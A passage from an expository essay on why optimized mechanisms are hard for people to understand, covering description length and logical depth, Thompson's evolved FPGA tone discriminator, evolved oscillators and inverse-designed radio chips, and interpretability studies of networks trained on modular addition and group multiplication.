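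*Simplicity* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) collects evidence that the same preference affects perception and memory. For example, people who see a small ellipse usually assume it is facing them, although a larger ellipse at a steep angle would look the same. The second interpretation works only if the angle is almost exactly right, and specifying it that precisely takes extra bits. The local learning coefficient similarly favours solutions that don't need precise settings.

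Chater and Vitányi point out that the idea is hard to test because its predictions depend on how the mind represents things, which psychologists dispute, and because people may prefer the simplest pattern but fail to find it. The trained parity network described earlier also failed to find the simplest solution.

Human and network biases also overlap early in learning. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained networks and people to sort items into a hierarchy of categories. The networks began by giving the same response to every input, based on how common each label was. People trained over three days showed signs of the same early strategy. This suggests that the functions that are simple for optimizers are, to some extent, also simple for people. The same may not be true of mechanisms, which none of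 these experiments examined.

### The cost of a new concept

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested explanations on people in six online experiments, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 participants, of whom 367 met the criteria for the analysis, mainly by passing practice questions. Each participant read a set of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien, a subject chosen because nobody has prior knowledge of it. The rules varied in length, in the number of newly defined concepts, and in how often terms were repeated.

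New concepts slowed people down the most. Increasing their number from one to five added roughly 20 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while greater length added about 10 seconds. Repeated terms had no statistically significant effect. None of these clearly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

People took longer to answer when the rules defined a concept on its own line and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out each time. The difference was 8 seconds in the food experiment and 13 seconds in the medical one. Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to help. They suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Each name also appeared only twice after its definition, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it.

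An example from Simon shows when naming repeated parts makes a description much shorter. A square array of 64 letters contains many repeated blocks. Defining a block of four letters takes five symbols, one for its name and four for its letters, so defining four such blocks takes 20. Two larger blocks built from these take another 10, and the whole array then takes 5, for a total of 35 symbols instead of 64. For just one quarter of the array, the same method takes 15 symbols instead of 16.

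### What the reader already knows

The length of Simon's description also depends on the reader. The same array takes 35 symbols to describe to someone who knows none of its blocks, 15 to someone who already knows the four small blocks, and 5 to someone who knows the two larger ones.

Algorithmic information theory has a measure for this. Conditional complexity, written K(x | y), counts the bits in the shortest program that turns the input y into the output x. If y stands for the concepts a person already has and x for an explanation of a mechanism, the number of extra bits the person needs is a rough measure of legibility:

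L(explanation | concepts the person has).

Education changes this number by adding concepts. The circuit with 11 gates that adds five bits is an example, because its explanation is short only for readers who know the block it uses. Learning the concepts has a cost too, so for a group of mechanisms the full cost is

L(concepts) + the sum of L(explanation | concepts) over all the mechanisms.

A course in electronics is worthwhile because filters and amplifiers appear in thousands of devices. If every new mechanism needed its own concepts, learning them in a course would take as much work as learning them from an explanation of the mechanism. A mechanism that is opaque today could therefore become legible without changing if someone finds concepts for it that people can learn and reuse.

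Conditional description length measures the total amount to learn, but people are also limited in how much they can hold in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, as Lage and colleagues note. The nine letters CIAFBINSA exceed that limit if read one at a time, but they are only three items to someone who knows the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. A long explanation whose steps can be followed separately may therefore be easier than a shorter one whose steps all depend on each other. Near-decomposability matters even when the number of bits is small.

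### Why short programs can be hard to read

The two Python programs below generate the same pattern, known as rule 30. The pattern starts from a row with one cell on and all the others off. Each cell's next state is its left neighbour's current state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on.

```
n=1
while 1:print(bin(n));n^=2*n|4*n
```

```
# Each cell is 1 (on) or 0 (off). One cell is on at the start.
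row = [1]

while True:
    print(row)
    # Add empty cells so that the pattern can grow at both ends.
    padded = [0, 0] + row + [0, 0]
    # Copy the left neighbour, but reverse it if the cell
    # or its right neighbour is on.
    row = [left ^ (cell | right)
           for left, cell, right in zip(padded, padded[1:], padded[2:])]
```

The short version stores the whole row as one binary number. Doubling the number moves every digit one place to the left, so combining n, 2n and 4n compares each cell with its neighbours. A reader of the long version can mirror the pattern by swapping `left` and `right` in the expression. In the short version, the same change requires rewriting the update as `n=4*n^(2*n|n)`, which is hard to work out without knowing that doubling shifts the digits.

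The short program leaves out names, comments and visible steps, which people need but the computer doesn't. A shortest possible program has almost no redundancy. Suppose a compression tool could shorten such a program by 1,000 bits, and the instructions for unpacking and running the result took 300 bits. The two together would be a program 700 bits shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. As Bennett (2012) explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, shortest programs are therefore incompressible up to a constant. A long one looks like a series of coin tosses, so reading one part barely helps a reader guess the next.

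This argument suggests that shortening a mechanism as far as possible won't necessarily make it easier to read. It doesn't explain why trained networks are opaque, because they are usually far from the shortest solution, as the trained parity network was.

### Short explanations that take too long to use

The long version of rule 30 is easy to read, but it doesn't help a person guess what the thousandth row looks like. Charles Bennett introduced the idea of logical depth for objects that have short descriptions but take a long time to compute from them. An object is deep if every program that produces it quickly is longer than necessary. More precisely, it is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits.

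Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, gives three examples. A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because the shortest program for it more or less copies it out, which is fast. The second million digits of pi may be deep. A small program can calculate them slowly, and the obvious fast program contains the full list, but nobody has ruled out a program that is both short and fast.

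A description can be complete and extremely short without being useful for prediction in practice. Chaitin's omega, the probability that a program typed at random will eventually stop, is a more extreme case. Its first n binary digits are enough to determine which of the roughly 2ⁿ programs of up to n bits stop, but doing so takes too long to be practical.

This matters for the conditional measure of legibility, because K(x | y) puts no limit on the time that the program takes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add such a limit to the two-part code. Among the programs P that can run within time T, they choose the one that minimizes

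|P| + the expected number of bits needed for the data given P.

The length of the chosen program, |P|, is the data's epiplexity. It measures how much structure an observer with that much computing power can use. The second term measures how much of the data still looks random to that observer. A conditional version applies to an observer who already has some information.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rule 30 and two similar rules, rule 15 and rule 54. All rules of this kind are equally short, because eight bits are enough to give the next state for each of the eight possible combinations of a cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps on a row of 64 cells. The models quickly learned rule 15, under which each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 steps shift the row. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they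 improved slowly and built up a lot of structure.

For rule 54, the best description also depended on the amount of computing power. Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that could work through the intermediate rows. With less computing power, the direct models did better, and their estimated epiplexity grew with computing power. They had probably learned to recognize moving patterns and predict the results of their collisions. Above a threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the epiplexity of the best model fell sharply, probably because it was just applying the rule 48 times.

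So an observer with little computing power may need a longer description than one with more. People can't carry out many steps in their heads either, so a catalogue of moving patterns might help them more than the eight-bit rule. These experiments used networks rather than people, and Finzi and colleagues think such a sudden drop is uncommon with natural data. Still, the results are a reason to measure legibility by the shortest explanation a person can use in the time available, which may be much longer than the shortest program.

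### Is legibility a matter of taste?

Researchers can test whether an explanation is legible by having people use it, rather than asking whether they like it. Lage and colleagues asked participants to predict what a system would recommend, to check a recommendation, and to decide whether a change in one input would make a recommendation right or wrong. In the experiments on length, questions about a change took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, and participants got more of them wrong. An explanation can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

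The results were also more consistent than we would expect if legibility were just a matter of taste. In 21 cases, a feature of the explanation or the type of question had a significant effect in at least one of the two settings, food or medicine. The effect clearly went in the same direction in both settings in 19 of those cases, and was inconclusive in one setting in the other two. Participants generally rated questions as harder when they took longer to answer, although people paid per task have a reason to prefer quick questions.

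A stricter test of whether people understand a mechanism is to change one part, such as a gate in one of the three-bit adders described earlier, and ask them to predict the result. People who know only what the mechanism computes can't do this.

The answers still depend on who takes the test, just as description length depends on the language. About 93% of the participants in Lage and colleagues' study came from the United States or Canada, and most had a university degree. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand as sets of rules, with at most about ten lines each, so the response times can't be applied to a neural network. Participants also received a correct explanation at the start, while an engineer examining an evolved circuit has to find one.

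## What did engineers find inside an evolved circuit?

The most famous evolved circuit tells two tones apart. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved it in the mid-1990s. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out most of how it operates, though popular accounts still present it as a complete mystery. The part they could not explain lies in the physics of the chip, not in the wiring.

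### A timing task without a clock

In the experiment that *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes, Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits software can rewire at any time. The chip had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, and he used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, or act as a multiplexer, which uses one input to choose between two others. A cell can send its result to any of its four neighbours or pass on a neighbour's signal. Setting up a cell takes 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits specifies a whole circuit.

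The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps back and forth between two levels, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting ticks while the input is high. A resistor and a capacitor would also work, since the capacitor charges at a known rate. Thompson provided neither a clock nor these components. A signal gets through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond, while the input stays high for 50 microseconds at 10 kHz and 500 at 1 kHz. Many people thought the task was impossible.

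The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation the best string survived unchanged, and the other 49 were offspring of parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. A computer loaded every string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. If i is the total for one burst, the score was

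fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ · (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |.

The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that just copies its input to its output scores zero. When he set both to 1, such circuits scored slightly above zero, and the search never progressed beyond them. Earlier attempts had failed because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, so small improvements did not raise it.

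### Five thousand generations

Popular accounts disagree about how long the search took. According to Thompson, it lasted two to three weeks, mostly because each circuit took five seconds to test. He reported that the best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was more or less copying its input. By generation 1,100, it held an almost steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 1,400 a different approach with very odd waveforms had replaced it. The output looked perfect at generation 3,500, though rare spikes remained until around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search continue and chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

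The waveforms looked odd because many of the evolved circuits used their cells as analog amplifiers, with voltages that varied continuously. Each cell consists of a few transistors that amplify strongly, so its output normally swings quickly to fully high or fully low, and engineers can treat it as a logic gate. This works only if they follow certain rules, mainly that a signal may loop back to an earlier gate only at set moments, such as the ticks of a clock. The experiment didn't enforce those rules, so the cells didn't have to behave as logic gates.

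### The cells that seemed to do nothing

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first removed everything without a wired path to the output, which left about half of the circuit. A program then clamped randomly chosen cells, fixing their output at 0 or 1, and kept each clamp if the score held up. At the end, 32 working cells remained.

A few cells in Thompson's evolved circuit had no wired path to its output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held those cells' outputs constant. For most of them the effect was small, such as an occasional stray pulse. Only one made a severe difference. Nothing used its output, but two of the circuit's working connections ran through it. A popular version of the story says that the circuit has 37 logic gates, five of them connected to nothing, and that it stops when those five lose power, but Thompson did not cut the cells' power.

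Thompson first guessed that these cells affected the others through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis showed that they all lie on or right next to the paths that carry signals from one part of the circuit to the other two, and that the circuit depends on the exact delays along those paths. When Thompson and Layzell changed the delays in a simulation, the result was similar to interfering with the cells. So the cells fine-tune some sensitive delays, although how they do this electrically is still unclear.

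### Measuring a pulse while nothing moves

Thompson and Layzell published their analysis in 1999. They noticed that the output was always fully high or fully low, even when the input lay between the two frequencies, so they tried treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate. This gave them a logic diagram with three parts, which they called A, B and C.

Parts A and B contain feedback loops that break the rules of digital design. But they also contain many gates, such as AND and OR, in which one input can determine the output. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates blocks every loop in A and B, and all their gates settle within 20 nanoseconds. Part C is a multiplexer that feeds its output back to itself, so it can store one bit. The circuit's output comes from this loop.

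The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. Thompson and Layzell therefore tried single pulses, which the circuit had never received during evolution. A short pulse switched the output to high, and a long one switched it back to low. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference if they lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. So the circuit measures how long the input was high, not its frequency, and its output settles within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

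This was hard to believe, because the logic diagram implied that the whole circuit is inactive during the pulse, so nothing seemed able to keep track of the time. Thompson and Layzell found that the chip's power consumption dropped to its idle level during a pulse. They also monitored at least one signal in every loop while the circuit was working, and found no activity. In case very brief pulses were circulating unseen, they built a detector out of two spare cells, and it found none.

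Next they simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances (small unintended stores of charge), but the simulated circuit never did the task. The simulations did confirm that everything in the circuit settles within a few tens of nanoseconds. They then rebuilt the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, matching the relative delays, and that version didn't work either.

Thompson and Layzell found the most useful clue by studying the circuit's ancestors. The first circuit in the run that responded to frequency at all oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had only changed details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell didn't use. The logic diagram, which engineers would normally use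 to describe a circuit, therefore didn't show the change that made the whole solution possible.

Part A of the final circuit behaves in a similar way. When a pulse ends, A starts to oscillate in one of two patterns. In the first 100 nanoseconds, parts B and C turn the difference between these patterns into a steady output, which C holds until the next pulse ends.

### A partial explanation

Thompson and Layzell understood the second half of this process well enough to simulate it, but they could not find what makes A start in one pattern or the other. Something in the chip must change slowly during the pulse, and they guessed that charge builds up or drains away on an unknown stray capacitance. They ruled out circulating pulses, interference between two oscillations, gates hovering between 0 and 1, and the chip warming itself up.

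A more important question for practical use was whether the circuit might suddenly fail after running well for weeks. Even simple systems with feedback can do this, and a search that tests each circuit for five seconds would not detect it. The analysis showed that all the gates return to the same known state every time the input goes high, so problems have little chance to build up. Thompson and Layzell concluded that such a failure was highly unlikely, even though they could not say how the circuit keeps time.

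The analysis also shows that the circuit does not divide cleanly into parts with separate functions. A, B and C can be given rough jobs, and "start in one of two patterns, read the pattern, hold the answer" is a fair summary. But in the moments after a pulse, all three parts affect each other, and the result depends on delays of a few nanoseconds between them. Replacing B with a different circuit for the same logical function would probably break the whole circuit. Thompson was not surprised by the lack of separate modules, since nothing in the encoding favoured them.

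### Small, but tied to one piece of silicon

The circuit is simple in that it uses very few parts. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, though he added that a genius might prove him wrong. He suggested that the circuit uses so few cells because populations in searches like this one tend to drift towards designs that most mutations don't harm. If only 32 of the 100 cells matter, mutations to many of the others do nothing, like changes along flat directions in a network.

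However, the circuit depends on conditions that a circuit diagram would not show, such as temperature. During evolution the chip was at about 31 °C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to dip briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening, stray pulses appeared for the 1 kHz tone. Digital circuits, by contrast, usually behave the same at every temperature up to some limit and then fail abruptly.

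The circuit's performance also depended on where it sat on the chip. Thompson loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, and the previously best circuit scored about 7% lower. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect behavior. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

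So the 1,800 bits specify the circuit only for someone who has that particular chip. In terms of description length, the chip is part of the language used to describe the circuit, and that language differs slightly from chip to chip. A full description would have to include the physical details that the circuit relies on, which may take far more than 1,800 bits. Thompson proposed scoring each design on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would penalize designs that rely on the peculiarities of one chip.

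Thompson's evolved circuit is weaker evidence for the mismatch thesis than its fame suggests. It is a single circuit, and Thompson didn't build an understandable one for comparison. Doing so would be easy with a clock, but it is less clear whether an understandable design would fit into 100 cells without a clock.

### Transistors that picked up a radio signal

Other experiments at Sussex produced similar surprises. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempts to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Programmable switches on a board could connect the transistors in any combination. The target frequency was 25 kHz, and 10 of 20 runs came within 1% of it.

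These oscillators were hard to explain. Swapping the transistors for others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the expected stray capacitance didn't oscillate. One circuit stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Once reloaded, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it.

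A few circuits scored well without oscillating stably. The score rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, because otherwise the search had nothing to start from. It also rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. These circuits met both conditions by amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and the waves were steady enough during each two-millisecond test. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. When someone brought a hand near such a circuit, its output voltage rose.

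The radio is the strangest of these results but also the easiest to explain. It has an aerial and an amplifier, and anyone who knows what those do can see why it scored well. The ordinary oscillators did what Layzell wanted, but he never found out exactly how they worked. A surprising solution therefore isn't necessarily harder to explain than an ordinary one. Bird and Layzell add that tighter constraints on the search would make the circuits easier to understand, but would also remove any advantages that unconventional designs have.

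### The experiment on modern chips

Thompson's experiment was difficult to repeat for two decades because the manufacturer stopped making his chip and newer FPGAs used secret formats for the strings that configure them. Then programmers worked out the format for the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used this chip to evolve a circuit that produces pulses at a set rate.

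Whitley and colleagues first loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a variation an engineer could tolerate. The evolved circuit was far more sensitive. On three other chips, it gave no output on two and ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz, on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped, but it recovered as the chip cooled. The dependence on a particular chip is therefore not peculiar to Thompson's hardware.

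*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a new tone discriminator, evolved on an iCE40 FPGA by following Thompson's experiment. The method tests over 130 times more configurations per second than previous approaches, so researchers could evolve many tone discriminators and check whether they all keep time in the same way.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

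Thompson's circuit was hard to explain partly because its physics was hidden. Some recent radio chips are hard to explain even though computers can simulate the relevant physics. At very high frequencies, the shape of every piece of metal affects how a signal travels. Engineers typically start with a layout of familiar elements and then adjust it, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* notes that the transistor circuits and the metal structures around them also affect each other strongly. This makes it hard to design one without the other.

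In 2024, researchers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras designed wireless chips without the familiar circuit elements. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes their method, which combines a neural network with an evolutionary algorithm. The network predicts how a pattern of metal will transmit and reflect signals, and the algorithm varies the patterns and tests how well they perform. This takes minutes, whereas conventional algorithms may take weeks. In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, says of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports that the prototypes outperformed the best silicon circuits in bandwidth, power and efficiency.

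*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes an even simpler search, used by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. The search divides up to seven layers of metal into small pixels and starts from a simple shape such as a spiral. It then adds or removes metal at a random pixel, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change only if performance improves. One component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts, about the number of ways to set 1,076 pixels on or off. A factory has made the chips, and they work. Chenna says he and Hashemi can't explain why the shapes work. Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, says he can't explain why they beat his own designs.

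The layout is a known pattern of about a thousand bits per component, and no unknown capacitance is involved. An engineer can predict the effect of flipping any one bit, but only by running the simulation, just as rule 30's thousandth row could be predicted only by running the rule.

These statements come from news articles and interviews, though, not from a long effort to analyze a chip. Thompson's circuit also looked impossible to understand until he and Layzell spent time on it. Some of the disorder may be superficial, because the search keeps any pixel that helps even slightly. A procedure like Thompson's clamping, which restored pixels one by one and kept the changes that barely affected performance, might leave a much tidier shape. If the chips do outperform every human design, there is also no equally good design that people understand to compare them with.

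A machine can also design a radio chip in the conventional way. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had a coding agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 use standard engineering software to design a transmitter for frequencies of 240 to 251 GHz. Working partly on its own, the agent produced an oscillator, power drivers, a frequency doubler, an antenna and the networks that connect them. Any radio engineer would recognize these parts and know what they do. The chip's specifications differ from those of the other chips, so we can't tell how much performance, if any, is lost by using a design that people can understand. But the contrast suggests that the strange layouts come from searching pixel by pixel for a better score, not from having a machine as the designer.

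### What carries over to neural networks

A trained neural network's weights are numbers in a file, so it has nothing like the unknown capacitance in Thompson's chip. Anyone can copy the weights exactly and run them on another computer, with at most tiny rounding differences. Researchers can also record the value of every unit at every step without disturbing the computation. Thompson and Layzell often could not do this, because connecting a probe sometimes changed the circuit's behavior or stopped it from working. In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, Layzell (1998) notes that test equipment can't reach the individual elements inside an FPGA, and that simulations can't reproduce all the physical properties a circuit might rely on.

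Two circuits in Layzell's survey evolved entirely in simulation, so they suggest what can be hard to understand about a circuit even when nothing is hidden. One was an earlier design of Thompson's, an oscillator with a period of 0.25 milliseconds made from gates with delays of about a nanosecond. Analysis produced a short explanation: the circuit combines two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, which produces a slow beat, as two slightly mistuned guitar strings do. The other was a filter by John Koza that sends high notes to one loudspeaker and low notes to another. Engineers build this as two independent filters, but the evolved version has many connections between the two halves, which suggests that a fully visible mechanism may still not divide into parts with separate jobs.

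The methods of the 1999 analysis apply to neural networks better than its puzzle does. Thompson and Layzell argued that watching a system in normal operation reveals little about its mechanism, because its behavior mostly reflects the task. They learned more by giving the circuit unusual inputs, holding parts of it at fixed values, and studying the ancestor in which the ability first appeared. Researchers can do all of this with a neural network, using saved copies from earlier in training as the ancestors.

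One of Thompson's difficulties also applies to neural networks, and it gets worse with size. In one corner of the chip, clamping any single cell lowered the score by too little for his program to detect. The program therefore went on to clamp every cell there, which made the circuit noticeably worse. He had to finish by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp. That was feasible with 100 cells, but a large network can have billions of weights, and many of them may matter only in combination.

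## What do networks learn when we know the right answer?

Small arithmetic tasks, unlike those the evolved circuits solved, have a textbook method that gets every case right, so researchers can compare it with whatever method an optimizer finds. The best-studied task is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112. People add two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Small neural networks also learn to get these sums right, but they compute them using sine and cosine waves.

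### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. The network got nearly all the other sums right, and the researchers worked out its method from the weights.

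The network puts the numbers on a circle. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn, so the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle for every number. It combines those of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb).

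Together they give the position of a + b on the circle. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the wrap-around at 113 needs no separate step. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

At frequency 14, for example, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. The angles add up to 210.3°, the angle of the right answer, 37. But 45 is only 3.2° away, so it scores 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this weakness of a single circle, on which answers close to the right one also score high. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores for 100 + 50 if all five count equally.

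| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

All five waves peak together only at 37. Everywhere else they partly cancel, and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

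A weighted sum of these five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. To test the explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed each of the five frequencies from the scores in turn, and the loss rose sharply every time. When they instead kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise.

### Why the waves are cheap

Memorizing the whole table would require storing 12,769 separate answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the table can instead be built from a few shared wave patterns. Each number needs only ten values, a sine and a cosine at each of five frequencies. The network's last step, which maps 512 hidden units to 113 possible answers, could have used 113 independent directions but used about ten.

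The textbook method looks simpler to people because they already know the number line. A network would first have to learn the order of the 113 symbols, then pick out one exact total between 0 and 224. Neighbouring totals are so close together on a line that separating them probably takes large weights. On the five circles, when the correct answer is 37, 38 scores far below it.

A person who added with waves would need a table of sines and a lot of time. The network's weights already store the sine values, and a weight of 0.71 is no harder to store or use than a weight of 1. Frequency 14 is also no harder than frequency 1, because the symbols start out in no particular order. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes how these features emerge to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random initial weights give some frequencies a head start.

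### Cutting the pizza

The rotation method multiplies sines and cosines of a by sines and cosines of b. A transformer can do this with attention, which controls how much each input position contributes to the next step. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention at a constant value and found that networks still learned modular addition, but with a different algorithm. They called the new algorithm the pizza and the rotation method the clock.

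The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls into.

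It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units because a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If t is the direction of the midpoint, then

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

This doubles the angle, which turns both 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock into 4 o'clock. The final score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and it shrinks to zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the two sums are different. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three circles got all of them right.

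Zhong and colleagues then gradually varied the strength of the attention. Networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock algorithm when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock. Some networks may use both at once. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged their numbers in circles clean enough to pass a strict test. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

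### One scheme behind the variants

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, the pizza and the solutions of simpler networks are all versions of one scheme. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

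The theorem doesn't help directly with 113, which is prime, but the circles do something similar. The closest neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45 at frequency 14, and 79 and 108 at frequency 35. A hidden unit responds to a stretch of one circle, which narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours. Groups from different circles overlap at the right answer.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that this takes few frequencies. If m frequencies are chosen at random for a modulus n, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ as long as

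m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a modulus of 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead of 10% of the maximum score. For a modulus of 12,769, eight are enough. In experiments, the number of frequencies also grew with the logarithm of the modulus. Replacing the hidden units with fitted sine waves did not reduce accuracy in most of the networks tested, which had up to four layers. This suggests that some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues could not classify also use waves.

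The common scheme helps us recognize a solution, but it leaves out details that help predict mistakes. For example, only the pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. McCracken and colleagues also can't explain why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable table of input values use all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, while networks with such a table or another layer use only a handful.

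### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers disagreed more seriously about networks that learn to combine rearrangements. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, counting the one that leaves them in place. Doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement, and there are 14,400 (120 × 120) such combinations to learn. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and modular addition is another example.

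Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks by extending the idea of rotation. Rotations and rearrangements can both be written as matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for rearrangements a and b gives the matrix for the two combined. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network performs this multiplication. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and takes the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The trace is largest when c is correct. Two basic families of matrices, known as irreducible representations, explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores.

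Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the signals going into each hidden unit took only a few values. For example, all rearrangements that put a particular card in a particular place might produce the same value. Mathematicians call such a set a coset. In their account, groups of units rule out statements like "card 1 ends up in place 5", and 25 such statements are enough to identify any rearrangement. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a simple circuit that tracks whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

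They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. For the simplest matrices that represent rearrangements, the trace is the number of cards that stay in place. If we apply the correct rearrangement, undo c, and take the trace, we get the number of cards that both rearrangements put in the same place. Counting shared statements gives the same number, so we can't tell from the scores which method the network uses.

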